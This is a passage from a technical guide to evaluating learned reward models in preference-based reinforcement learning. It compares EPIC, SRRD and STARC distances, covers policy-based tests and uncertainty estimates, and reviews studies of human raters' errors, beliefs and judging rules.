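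Another problem is that EPIC's averages include impossible steps, because they pair each state with randomly drawn next states. Suppose the true reward for the running robot is the distance it moves forward. A program can calculate this by subtracting the old position from the new one, or by multiplying the robot's recorded speed by the length of a step. If the simulator moves the robot by exactly speed times step length, the two versions agree on every step the robot can take but disagree on impossible ones. With a discount of 0.99, canonicalising turns the first version into 1% of the robot's new position, minus a constant, while the second still depends on speed. The EPIC distance between two correct versions of the same reward can therefore be large. Writing the true reward in terms of inputs that the reward model also receives, such as speed, reduces this risk.

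The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a variant called DARD, which measures differences between rewards more accurately by accounting for the environment's dynamics. Skalse and colleagues object that DARD can still depend on the rewards of impossible steps.

Missing data causes a related problem. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) considered cases where rewards are known only for recorded steps. They shaped a constant reward in 1,000 random ways and canonicalised the same step each time. With all steps recorded, the canonicalised reward was always the same, as it should be. Its standard deviation was 2.84 with about 33% of steps missing and 7.36 with 77% missing. The paper's own measure, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), uses seven averages in its canonical form, compared with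 three in EPIC. Five of the seven pair states only with states that can follow them, so the steps needed are more likely to have been recorded. SRRD needs more computation than EPIC for the same number of samples. Missing data is a problem for an experimenter who has only a log of game scores, but not for one who can run both rewards as programs.

### The objection that EPIC is not sound

Skalse and colleagues call a distance sound if a small value guarantees a small loss relative to what is at stake. More exactly, there must be a constant U such that, whenever the learned reward rates policy 2 at least as highly as policy 1,

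true return of policy 1 − true return of policy 2 ≤ U × range × distance

The range is the difference in true return between the best and worst possible policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that EPIC is unsound in every environment.

The proof starts with two opposite rewards, makes both very small, and adds to each almost the same large component, which doesn't affect which policy is better. This component dominates the correlation between the two rewards, so the distance between them approaches zero even though they still favour opposite policies.

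A learned reward can have a small EPIC distance from the true reward and still lead to the worst possible policy. Suppose an agent presses "up" or "down" at each step, then lands on the left or the right with equal probability either way. Both rewards give 1 for landing on the left and −1 for landing on the right. The true reward adds 0.1 for "up" and subtracts 0.1 for "down", and the learned reward does the opposite. Canonicalising changes neither reward, because all the averages for landing and pressing are zero. The correlation is 0.98 and the EPIC distance is 0.10, but an agent trained on the learned reward will always press "down", which is the worst policy under the true reward. Replacing 0.1 with 0.01 reduces the distance to 0.01, but the agent still learns the same policy.

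The actual loss of 0.2 per step is within the limit that Gleave and colleagues proved, which is about 3.2 per step with a K of 2. But no policy could lose more than 0.2 per step, so the limit provides no protection. A test of human feedback could have the same problem in any game where luck affects the score more than skill does. Raters who notice only the lucky outcomes would produce a reward model that correlates highly with the true reward but contains no useful information about how to play.

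The EPIC distance between two reward functions can also be above zero when they rank all policies identically. Suppose only one action in one state earns a reward, and that action leads at random to one of two places. One reward function gives 1 for the first place and 0.1 for the second, and the other reverses these amounts. Under both functions, policies that take the action more often score higher, so the rankings are the same.

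### What STARC changes

The alternative proposed by Skalse and colleagues is a family of distances called STARC, for Standardised Reward Comparison. STARC also canonicalises, rescales and compares, but its canonical form removes differences between possible next states that average out, as well as shaping. The simplest version averages over the places an action really leads to:

C(s, a) = average over next states s′ of [R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γ × V(s′)]

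V(s) is the discounted return that some fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random, would earn from state s. In the example with the buttons, the landing rewards average to zero and disappear. This leaves 0.1 and −0.1 for the true reward and −0.1 and 0.1 for the learned one, so after rescaling they are as far apart as possible. In the two-state world, the random policy's values are 1 in both states under the true reward, and 1 and −3 under the shaped copy. Both rewards again become −0.5 for moving to A and 0.5 for moving to B.

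Skalse and colleagues proved that every STARC distance is sound and is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. They also proved that if the distance is large, some choice based on the learned reward causes a large loss. The constants in these guarantees depend on the environment, so a distance of 0.1 doesn't translate directly into a percentage of lost return. The proofs assume finitely many states and actions. In tests on small random environments, the STARC version with this canonical form tracked regret more closely than EPIC did.

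Computing STARC requires knowledge of how the environment responds to actions, which running the simulator can provide. The experimenter must also estimate V, usually by training another neural network. Skalse and colleagues say their distances take little computation. Nyanhongo and colleagues disagree, because estimating V can take as much computation as the policy training that a direct comparison is meant to avoid.

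The estimates can also be poor. Skalse and colleagues compared rewards for a simulated arm using a distance that runs from 0 (equivalent) to 2 (opposite). They got 0.90 for a shaped copy of the true reward, which should be 0, and 1.71 for its exact negative, which should be 2. The rewards were in the expected order, but the values were badly wrong. An experimenter should therefore always include a shaped copy of the true reward, to see what the estimate is when the true distance is zero.

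EPIC's canonical form does not depend on the environment's rules, so it counts reward differences that have no effect in the current environment but could matter in another. In the example, agreement about the landing rewards would matter if the buttons began to influence where the agent lands. STARC instead measures whether two rewards rank policies alike in one particular environment, which is usually what matters for a study in a single simulator.

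### Which measure to use

| What the experimenter wants to know | Measure | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model rank recorded behaviour correctly? | Pair accuracy or TAC | Both returns for each held-out segment | Ignores sizes, and shaping can lower it |
| Are the sizes of the differences right too? | Pearson correlation of returns | The same | Shaping and a few extreme segments can distort it |
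| Would the reward still be right if the environment changed? | EPIC | Both rewards for any step, including impossible ones | A small distance can hide opposite policies |
| How similar are rewards known only on recorded steps? | SRRD | A log of steps with both rewards | Still depends on which steps the log contains |
| Do the rewards rank policies alike in this simulator? | STARC | A simulator and an estimate of V | Noisy estimates and more computation |

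*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) orders a different set of measures from weak to strong. The weakest checks only whether the learned reward leads to the same best actions, and the strongest requires the full reward to match. A study of human feedback needs a stronger measure than the weakest, because raters could identify the best behaviour and still be unable to tell mediocre behaviour from bad.

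For the small study, pair accuracy is the natural main result because it is in the same units as the raters' agreement rate. Pearson correlation takes no extra work. Gleave and colleagues found that return correlation worked reasonably well for Cheetah and Hopper, where the rewards they compared were all shaped similarly. EPIC or STARC is worth adding if the raters may have rewarded progress. Low pair accuracy with a small EPIC or STARC distance suggests that the model learned a shaped version of the right reward, and that the low accuracy overstates the harm.

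### How uncertain the result is

The human-trained model's 86% accuracy comes from 19,900 pairs, but these are combinations of only 200 segments. Treating the pairs as independent would give a margin of error of about half a percentage point. If the returns are roughly normally distributed, the real margin is about 2 points. The experimenter can estimate it by bootstrapping, which means drawing 200 segments (not pairs) at random with replacement, recalculating the accuracy, and repeating this a few thousand times.

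Two other sources of uncertainty are the random starting weights and the choice of raters. If five training runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, their average has a standard error of 0.45 points. For the raters, the experimenter can use the 20 models that were each trained without one rater. These models share most of their data, so their scores differ much less than scores from 20 new groups of raters would. With 20 raters, the standard error is about 4.2 times the standard deviation of the scores, so a standard deviation of 0.3 points gives a standard error of 1.3 points. Multiplying by 4.2 also magnifies random variation in training, so all these models should start from the same weights.

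If the three sources are independent, the experimenter can combine them by adding the squares of their standard errors and taking the square root. The combined standard error is about 1.7 points, which gives a margin of 3.4 points either way.

Published intervals often cover only part of this uncertainty. In the maze experiment, the 95% interval for the distance between the true reward and the reward learned from comparisons runs from 0.0566 to 0.0571 with the mixture of steps. This interval covers only the error in measuring the distance for one trained model, and a second model trained in the same way could fall well outside it. For AIRL, the researchers trained five models and kept the one whose policy earned the highest true return.

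Small sets of pairs are a problem too. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) reports that TAC reliably predicted preferences between trained racing agents only when the set of earlier preferences was large enough. The full set had 400 preferences, but the paper's main experiments collected only ten per round, for at most four rounds.

A comparison between the human-trained model and a control can be more precise than either score alone, because a segment that is hard to rank tends to lower both. The experimenter should therefore draw the same segments for both models in every bootstrap round and record the difference between their scores.

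## Testing the learned reward by the behaviour it produces

A reward model can rank every held-out recording correctly and still give high rewards to bad behaviour that nobody recorded. To find such errors, the experimenter trains a policy to maximise the learned reward and scores the policy's behaviour with the true reward function.

### Procedure and score

The experimenter stops updating the reward model and trains a new policy on its predictions, then runs that policy for many episodes and averages the true return. A second policy trains directly on the true reward, with the same algorithm, settings and number of steps. The normalised return is the first policy's true return divided by the second's, and regret is the difference between the two returns.

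Suppose the policy trained on the true reward earns 1,000 points and the one trained on the learned reward earns 400. The normalised return is 0.40 and the regret is 600. If an untrained robot already earns 200 points before it falls over, 0.40 overstates how much training on the learned reward helped. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the initial policy's return from both returns, which gives 200 / 800, or 0.25.

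The subtraction also prevents misleading ratios when returns are negative. In one robot-arm experiment, the policy trained on the true reward earned −5.56 and the one trained on the learned reward earned −42.7. Dividing the second return by the first gives 7.7, which wrongly suggests that the policy trained on the learned reward did much better.

The test has to use a new policy, trained from scratch on the final reward model. In many studies a policy trains while the reward model is still learning, and it can end up behaving well even if the final reward model couldn't train a new one. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this on Cheetah with simulated answers in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They kept the number of questions the same and varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of questions. With more training, the original policy achieved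 a higher true return, but new policies trained on the frozen reward achieved a lower one. The researchers suspect that most of the clips then showed good running, so the reward model learned little about the clumsy behaviour a new policy starts with.

*EvIL* (2024) reports similar failures with rewards inferred from demonstrations. New policies earned negative returns in Ant and stopped improving early in three other robot tasks.

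### Errors that only an agent finds

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues trained reward models for three robot-arm tasks on 52,326 oracle answers each.

| Task | Held-out pairs ranked correctly | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
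| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In nearly all the feeding recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, and the trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. In the reaching task, fast movement coincided with slightly higher rewards in the recordings, so the robot learned to spin its arm. The held-out pairs didn't reveal either error because their recordings had the same bias.

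The policy test can also reveal harm from rater error that pair accuracy misses. Tien and colleagues tried some of the simulated raters described earlier, including one that follows the Bradley-Terry model with a beta of 1. Reward models trained on this rater's answers ranked held-out pairs at least as well as those trained on oracle answers, but produced much worse policies. In one experiment the rater mislabelled less than 3% of the pairs, and training the reward model on more of its answers seemed to make the policy worse.

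### What else affects the score

A policy may perform poorly because the learning algorithm failed to optimise the learned reward. Tien and colleagues check for this by also scoring both policies with the learned reward. In the reaching task, the spinning policy scored 45.0 under the learned reward, while the policy trained on the true reward scored only 3.4. The algorithm had therefore optimised the learned reward successfully, and the reward itself was wrong.

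On Cheetah, with the same number of preferences, the result was the opposite. The policy trained on the learned reward had a normalised return of only 0.36. Under the learned reward, it scored 191, while the policy trained on the true reward scored 816. The algorithm had therefore failed to find behaviour that scored much higher on the reward it was optimising. An experimenter who looked only at the 0.36 would wrongly blame the reward model, and perhaps the raters.

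Exploration can have a large effect too. With about 3,400 answers, the Atari agents of Ibarz and colleagues scored about 1,400 in Enduro. An earlier system with a different learning algorithm and a similar number of answers scored 0 in Enduro, but it did better in Beamrider, with 10,000 points against 4,000.

Returns also vary by chance from one policy to another, so each condition needs several policies. Suppose that in the small study the policy trained on the true reward runs 200 metres, while those trained on oracle answers average 184 and those trained on human answers average 152, giving normalised returns of 0.92 and 0.76. The shortfall with human answers is 0.24, of which 0.08 also occurs with oracle answers, so the difference between human and oracle answers accounts for the remaining 0.16. If the normalised returns of individual policies have a standard deviation of 0.10, a gap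 of about 0.15 can be detected with five policies per condition, and one of about 0.09 with ten. Training one policy on each of the five reward models already available per condition accounts for chance variation in both reward-model and policy training, but not in the choice of raters.

The test can also make a bad reward look good, particularly in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns only from a fixed set of recordings. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the true rewards in recordings of Hopper with zeros, random numbers or their negatives. The resulting policies often did much better than those that had made the recordings, and sometimes better than policies trained on the true reward.

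Li and colleagues explain that offline algorithms avoid actions whose consequences the recordings don't show. In many datasets a recording stops when the robot fails, so the longest recordings show the best behaviour. A policy that tries to stay within the recorded behaviour for as long as possible therefore learns to avoid failure, whatever the rewards are. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) found that zero or constant rewards worked about as well as the true reward on many standard offline datasets.

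The remedy is another control, a policy trained on a constant reward. If that policy reaches a normalised return of 0.70 and the policy trained on human answers reaches 0.75, we can attribute only 0.05 to the answers. This control is also useful in a live simulator if episodes end when the robot falls, because a constant positive reward then favours staying upright.

### Human and oracle answers on three walking tasks

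In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) used the policy test to compare a large crowd with an oracle labeller. They trained Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, to stand, walk and run. For each task, one policy learned from the simulator's own reward, one from oracle answers and one from human answers, with ten runs of each.

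Training lasted 500,000 steps. Feedback came in ten rounds, the first at step 10,000 and the last at step 190,000. In each round, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs of clips. They could choose either clip, call the two equal or answer "cannot tell", and the most common answer became the label. The researchers dropped pairs whose label was "cannot tell", and each run used a random 100 of the rest. In total, 2,033 people gave about 280,000 judgements.

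This study averages the normalised return over all of training, so slow learning and a poor final policy both lower the score. A policy could score 0.60 by staying at 0.60 throughout, or by spending half its training at 0.20 and the other half at 1.00. The researchers therefore also split the results at the last round of feedback.

| Part of training | Answers | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
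| All 500,000 steps | Human | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| | Oracle | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Up to the last round | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Oracle | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After the last round | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Oracle | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Almost all of the difference arose after the last round. Until then, the two kinds of answers often disagreed but produced nearly equal policies.

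#### The human advantage after the first round

The robot had received no feedback before the first round, so the crowd and the oracle labeller judged the same pairs. After 20,000 more steps of training, the policies trained on the crowd's labels were better than those trained on the oracle labeller's in all three tasks, with normalised returns of 0.66 against 0.54 for standing, 0.87 against 0.69 for walking and 1.01 against 0.96 for running. Yet the crowd's labels matched the oracle labeller's on only 71% of these pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running.

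Metcalf and colleagues attribute the advantage to ties. The crowd called many pairs equal, while the oracle labeller never did. In the first round the robot was mostly flailing, so many pairs probably differed very little in return. The oracle labeller still picked a winner each time, so the reward model was trained to treat tiny differences as real preferences. If this explanation is right, an oracle labeller with a threshold for ties should remove much of the human advantage. The ties also lowered the matching rates, since each counted as a mismatch.

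#### The reversal when behaviours become alike

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that once the robot's behaviour is close to the target, people can no longer guide it as well as the oracle labeller can. The clearest case is standing, where the human-trained policy stayed at about 0.60 while the oracle-trained one rose to 0.96. The simulator's reward for standing depends on torso height and angle, so the oracle labeller can detect a slightly straighter back, but a viewer comparing two robots that are both on their feet may see no important difference.

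Carelessness is an unlikely cause. If each of 50 raters independently picked the better clip 60% of the time, the majority would be right on about 90% of pairs. The raters also agreed more as training went on, with Fleiss' kappa rising from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. So the raters probably shared their remaining errors, such as accepting any robot that stood up or preferring a style of movement that the reward ignores. The robot that learned to walk from human answers was running, with both feet off the ground at times.

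The evidence that late answers were worse is mixed, though. Agreement with the oracle labeller fell in the last two rounds for walking, but rose slightly for standing and running. The gap also opened just when feedback stopped, at step 190,000. Until then, each new round could correct whatever mistakes the policy had begun to exploit, so the crowd's reward models may have had similar weaknesses all along.

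After the first round, each policy also generated its own clips, so people and the oracle labeller judged different pairs. A control model trained on oracle labels for the crowd's later pairs would show how much of the gap came from the labels rather than the clips. The ten human-trained runs drew on the same crowd labels, so the variation among them doesn't show how much the results would change with another crowd.

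#### Selecting pairs on which raters agreed

Metcalf and colleagues tested whether agreement, which is easy to measure without a known reward, identifies the most useful answers. Using data from the first round, they trained on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest and a random 100.

| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
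| Random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Training on the high-agreement pairs gave worse results than training on random pairs for standing and walking, and its advantage for running was small enough to be due to chance. One likely reason is that people agree most on easy pairs, which provide little information about what separates mediocre behaviour from good. The low-agreement pairs gave the worst results in every task, so agreement is somewhat informative, but discarding everything below an agreement threshold also removes useful answers. The comparison was fairly weak because only 173 pairs were usable, which meant that at least 27 were in both the high and the low set.

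### Six kinds of simulated feedback

In their 2025 experiments on learning from multiple feedback types, Metz and colleagues used programs to generate all the feedback from the true reward and from expert policies trained on it. No human raters took part, so the results show how different kinds of feedback work under controlled conditions, but not how well people give them.

| Feedback | How the program generated it |
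|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 according to the segment's return |
| Comparison | A preference for the segment with the higher return, leaving out near-ties |
| Demonstration | A segment of expert behaviour, which the reward model learned to prefer to random behaviour |
| Correction | An expert's better attempt from the same starting point as a recorded segment |
| Description | The average reward of a group of similar states and actions |
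| Descriptive preference | A preference between two such groups |

The researchers used ten environments: six simulated robots, a robot-arm task and three driving tasks. For each kind of feedback, they generated five datasets, usually of 10,000 items, and trained a reward model on each. They then trained new policies on the frozen reward models. In three environments, some kinds of feedback led to policies that performed as well as the experts. Policies did much worse in other environments, such as Ant and Swimmer, even though the feedback contained no added errors.

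The correlation between learned and true rewards on separate recordings was only weakly related to how well the policies did. In Ant, the learned rewards correlated closely with the true reward, but the policies were mediocre. In Humanoid, a human-shaped robot, the correlations were lower, yet some policies came close to expert performance, particularly with demonstrations.

The Humanoid result makes sense because reward models trained on demonstrations only had to tell expert behaviour from random behaviour. They could therefore steer a policy towards the expert even if they ranked mediocre attempts wrongly, which lowers the correlation. For Ant, the policy may have reached states missing from the recordings, where the researchers don't expect the learned rewards to be reliable. The learning algorithm could also be at fault. Scoring the expert policies with the learned reward would help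 to distinguish between these explanations.

The program imitated errors by adding random noise to the underlying rewards before generating the feedback. For comparisons, this mostly reversed preferences between segments with similar returns. More noise generally lowered the learned reward's correlation with the true reward, but moderate noise sometimes improved the policies, especially with corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that the noise kept the reward models from giving too much weight to tiny differences. Ties may have had the same effect on the walking tasks, which could explain the crowd's early advantage there.

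The researchers caution that the noise may understate human error, since people also click the wrong button or misunderstand the task. They recommend fitting the noise to measurements of real raters.

### When the two tests disagree

Pair accuracy and the policy test often give different results. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models for a language model, each with a different share of its training answers flipped, and treated each in turn as the true reward for the other nine. Judging from their figures, the more accurate of two reward models also led to the better policy about 73% of the time with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and about 83% of the time with a milder method that generates several responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Stronger optimisation gives a policy more opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors.

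#### Good match, poor policy

If the learned reward matches the true one on recordings but the policy trained on it performs poorly, the experimenter should first use the learned reward to score both that policy and one trained on the true reward. If the policy trained on the true reward scores higher, as on Cheetah, the problem is at least partly in the policy training, and the poor performance is not yet evidence against the raters. More training or a better-tuned algorithm may close the gap.

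If the poor policy gets the higher score, the reward model is wrong about behaviour outside the recordings. Comparing the two rewards again on the policy's own behaviour should confirm this. In the feeding task, Tien and colleagues measured EPIC distance on the training recordings and found that a reward learned from noisy answers was closer to the true reward (0.136) than one learned from oracle answers (0.165). On steps collected during policy training, the reward learned from oracle answers was closer (0.130 against 0.164).

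If policies trained on human answers fail in this way and those trained on oracle answers do not, the raters' answers contributed to the failure, even though they appeared to do little harm on the held-out pairs.

#### Poor match, good policy

If a learned reward matches the true reward poorly but still produces a good policy, the policy may have learned little from that reward, so the first check is the constant-reward control. If a policy trained on a constant reward does just as well, the policy test can't measure the quality of the feedback, and the poor match is the better evidence.

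If a policy trained on the constant reward does much worse than one trained on the learned reward, the feedback helped. A small EPIC or STARC distance would suggest that the raters rewarded progress towards the goal. If the distance is large, they may have recognised the best behaviour without ranking the rest correctly, as happened with the simulated demonstrations in Humanoid. In that case, their answers are good enough to train this policy in this environment, but they are a poor basis for a reward model that has to judge mediocre behaviour or train a policy where the best behaviour is out of reach.

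#### When both results are poor

Both tests can give poor results even when the raters answered perfectly. Tien and colleagues trained one reward model for the feeding task without information about where the food was. The preferences were correct, but the EPIC distance was 0.68, compared with 0.17 for a model with full information, and the robot succeeded in 4% of attempts. It brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward with the same missing information succeeded 99% of the time, so the information was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task. In such a case, a control reward model trained on oracle answers with the same inputs would also fail, which would show that the raters' answers were not the cause.

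## Telling random error from other causes of disagreement

If the oracle-trained control succeeds where the human-trained model fails, the raters' answers caused the failure. The raters may have made random errors, or they may have repeatedly departed from the known reward for the same reason.

### What averaging removes

Suppose two groups of raters each contradict the known reward in 22% of their answers. In the first group, every answer has the same 22% chance of being wrong. In the second, raters err 10% of the time on four fifths of the pairs and 70% of the time on the rest, where the clips are misleading. The experimenter can tell the groups apart by taking majority votes among more and more raters.

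| Raters per vote | Wrong votes, first group | Wrong votes, second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 12% | 18% |
| 5 | 7% | 17% |
| 19 | 0.3% | 19% |

Majority voting removes nearly all the errors in the first group but hardly changes the number of errors in the second, because the majority is usually wrong on the misleading pairs. In the small study, the common pairs allow this check.

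A pair that most raters get wrong usually has a cause other than random error, because random slips can't make a rater less accurate than a coin toss. A few such pairs will still occur by luck. If all 20 raters guessed on all 90 pairs, about two pairs would have 15 or more wrong answers, and the chance of six or more such pairs would be only about 1%.

Training reward models on different amounts of data can also distinguish random from systematic error. The experimenter trains models on a quarter, half and all of the human answers, then on the same amounts of control data, in which correct answers are flipped at random at the raters' error rate. If the models trained on human answers stop improving with more data while the control models keep improving, much of the raters' error is systematic.

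Ibarz and colleagues attributed the systematic part of the gap in their Atari games to raters having a different goal. But raters who accept the known reward as the goal can still disagree with the oracle labeller.

### Judging decisions instead of rewards

The oracle labeller ignores what happens after a clip ends, so a rater may disagree with it about a robot that is about to fall. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* gives a similar example. One clip ends just before a speeding car hits a brick wall. In the other, a car that was about to crash is only scraped. The first clip has the higher return because the scrape happens within its clip and the crash does not, but the researchers expect most viewers to prefer the second.

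They propose that people judge how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones. They call this shortfall the segment's regret, which is a different quantity from the regret of a policy trained on a learned reward. If actions always have predictable results, the formula is

segment regret = best return from the start − (return of the segment + best return from the end)

The best return from a position is what a perfect agent would earn from there onwards. Suppose a delivery van is ten moves from its destination. Each move costs 1 dollar, except the last, which earns 50. A coin worth 1 dollar lies beside the road. One clip shows the van driving straight for three moves. The other shows it leaving the road to collect the coin, returning, and moving forward once.

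| | Drives straight on | Fetches the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Best return from the start | 41 | 41 |
| Return of the clip | −3 | −2 |
| Best return from the end | 44 | 42 |
| Segment regret | 0 | 1 |

The oracle labeller picks the van that fetches the coin. A rater who judges by segment regret picks the direct van, because the detour wastes two moves to gain one dollar. With a beta of 1, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 27% chance that raters prefer the direct van if they judge by return, and 73% if they judge by segment regret.

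The researchers taught people a task with these rewards on a 10 by 10 grid. The grid also had costly brick roads, roadblocks, and sheep that ended the trip with a loss of 50 dollars. They designed the task so that bad driving was easy to recognise but the best route was hard to work out. Participants practised driving the van and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. After exclusions, the data contained 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

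The cross-entropy loss on these preferences was 0.62 for the formula based on return and 0.57 for the one based on segment regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means the formulas typically gave people's actual answers a probability of 54% and 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. Segment regret describes people better, but neither formula predicts individual answers well. Some of the remaining loss is unavoidable because neither formula allows for an answer of "same".

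Another result doesn't depend on how well either formula fits overall. Among pairs whose returns differed by the same amount, people tended to prefer the route that had improved the van's prospects more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. There would be no such correlation if people considered only the rewards inside the clip.

The choice of formula had less effect on the final policies when there was plenty of data. With about 180 answers or more, reward models based on either formula led to nearly optimal driving. With 18 to 90 answers, the formula based on segment regret led to nearly optimal driving more often than the one based on return. The researchers had also collected some of the pairs purely to help the formula based on return. Without those pairs, that formula led to worse driving than random moves.

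Answers based on segment regret can also contain information that answers based on return lack. Suppose a safe action earns nothing, and a risky one wins 11 dollars or loses 10 with equal probability. A rater who compares returns without error prefers the winning clip to the safe one, and the safe clip to the losing one. The order would be the same if the prize were 9 dollars, although the risk would no longer be worth taking. A rater who judges the decision prefers both risky clips to the safe one when the prize is 11 dollars, and prefers the safe clip to both when it is 9. An experimenter who counts every preference for the clip with the lower return as a mistake would penalise the more informative rater.

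### Changing the screen, the training or the question

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* describes experiments on whether people can switch between these ways of judging. All participants first learned the reward function, and the researchers excluded those who failed a comprehension test. They then changed one thing at a time and compared the results with a control group.

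In the first experiment, one group saw each clip's return and another saw its segment regret. In the second, participants learned to calculate one of the two and practised using it. In the third, participants received the same training but then answered questions about a different game, with a spaceship and new rewards. The fourth experiment changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

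The table gives the share of answers that matched each rule. The influenced groups are those the researchers steered towards that rule.

| What changed | Return: control group | Return: influenced group | Segment regret: control group | Segment regret: influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on the screen | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then another game | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
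| The question | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

In all four experiments, the control group's answers matched segment regret more often than return. The second control group matched segment regret 68.8% of the time but return only 53.7% of the time, so an experimenter who scored it only by return might conclude that its members were almost guessing. People trained to judge by return matched it 75.5% of the time. The control group's low score on return therefore reflects how its members chose to judge more than their ability.

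Asking about immediate outcomes brought answers about ten points closer to return. This is an easy improvement for an experimenter whose oracle labeller adds up rewards. Asking about decision-making had no clear effect, perhaps because people were already judging decisions.

These percentages may not be typical. The first experiment had about 40 people per group but included pairs chosen to bring out the difference between the two rules. The others had only nine or ten people per group. In the training experiment, the researchers excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group and 9 of 19 from the group trained on return, but only 1 of 11 from the group trained on segment regret, so the groups may have differed in more than their training.

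People who had learned to judge by return agreed more closely with the oracle labeller, but the rewards learned from their answers often led to poor driving. The researchers attribute this to the formula, whose output doesn't change when a constant is added to every step's reward. Such a constant can change the best policy. If each move earned 1 dollar instead of costing 1 dollar, for example, the best policy would be never to reach the destination. A control model trained on oracle answers to the same pairs would have the same weakness, so the poor driving isn't evidence against the raters.

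To test whether raters are judging the quality of decisions, an experimenter can write a second oracle labeller that prefers the segment with lower regret. The simulator can restore the states at the start and end of each clip, and a policy trained on the true reward can then be run from each state to estimate the best return available. If raters mostly agree with the second labeller on pairs where the two labellers disagree, the experimenter should change the question or the training formula before replacing the raters.

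### Beliefs about what the agent can do

Segment regret assumes that a perfect agent takes over when the clip ends, but a rater may expect a less capable one. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but a rater who expects the car to make mistakes has good reason to prefer the long one.

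They used videos from a driving simulator to test whether such beliefs affect answers. Before the questions, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift between lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in each pair showed legal driving, but one was faster and the other more cautious.

People who had seen the crash gave more cautious answers than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we pick one person at random from each group, the chance that the one who saw the crash is more cautious exceeds the chance of the reverse by 31 percentage points. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis covered 46 people per group out of 259 recruits and used only answers they gave with extremely high confidence, so the size of the effect among ordinary raters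 is uncertain.

Dandekar and colleagues also simulated the effect of wrong beliefs on a small grid with cliffs, where an agent made a fixed share of its moves at random. A simulated rater compared routes according to the share of random moves it assumed. When the agent made no random moves, a rater with the correct belief led to an average return of 7.92, while one who assumed 50% random moves led to 3.47. When half the moves were random, the correct belief again led to the highest return, −7.36, compared with −8.45 for a rater who assumed no random moves. But at 10% random moves, the correct belief led to a return of 1.47, lower than the 3.11 from assuming no random moves.

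An experimenter can look for this cause in pairs where one clip is riskier but nothing goes wrong in either. Raters who doubt the agent will prefer the cautious clip more often than the reward justifies. Asking them what they expect to happen next would help confirm this. A stronger test is to show half of the raters a fair sample of the agent's recent behaviour and see whether their answers change. The sample has to include failures, since otherwise raters would overestimate the agent.

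### Beliefs about how the world works

Raters can also misunderstand the environment. If they avoid a safe shortcut because they think it is dangerous, the reward model may learn that long routes are good in themselves. Shaheen, West and Zhang tested this effect in a randomised trial with 211 people, mostly undergraduates (*Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*).

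Participants helped plan routes for an elf who wanted a cookie on the far side of a grid full of holes. Some saw a grassy landscape and others an icy one. The researchers then told each person either that the ground was stable or that it was slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. The goal and the dangers stayed the same, and nobody saw the elf carry out a plan, so participants couldn't learn from the results.

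People gave feedback by choosing between two routes, dragging parts of a route to correct it, and placing obstacles to make the elf replan. The researchers measured how closely the resulting routes resembled the best routes for slippery ground. When people were told that the ground was stable, their feedback moved away from those routes by about one standard deviation in both landscapes. The researchers found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback, so switching from comparisons to corrections is unlikely to solve the problem.

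In the grassy landscape, the statistical analysis attributes a little over half of this change to people's ratings of the risk of slipping, compared with about a third in the icy one. The rest may include people doing what they thought the instructions called for. These shares are less certain than the total effect because the researchers randomly assigned the instructions but not the beliefs. The instructions also differed drastically, so ordinary misunderstandings may have smaller effects.

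The quiz in the small study tests only whether raters know the reward. Adding questions about how the environment works, such as whether a leaning robot will fall, would detect misunderstandings about it before the session. If a misunderstanding is found only after the session, the experimenter can explain the true rule to half the raters and repeat some questions. Answers that change after the explanation were probably based on the false belief.

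### Errors tied to a feature of the behaviour

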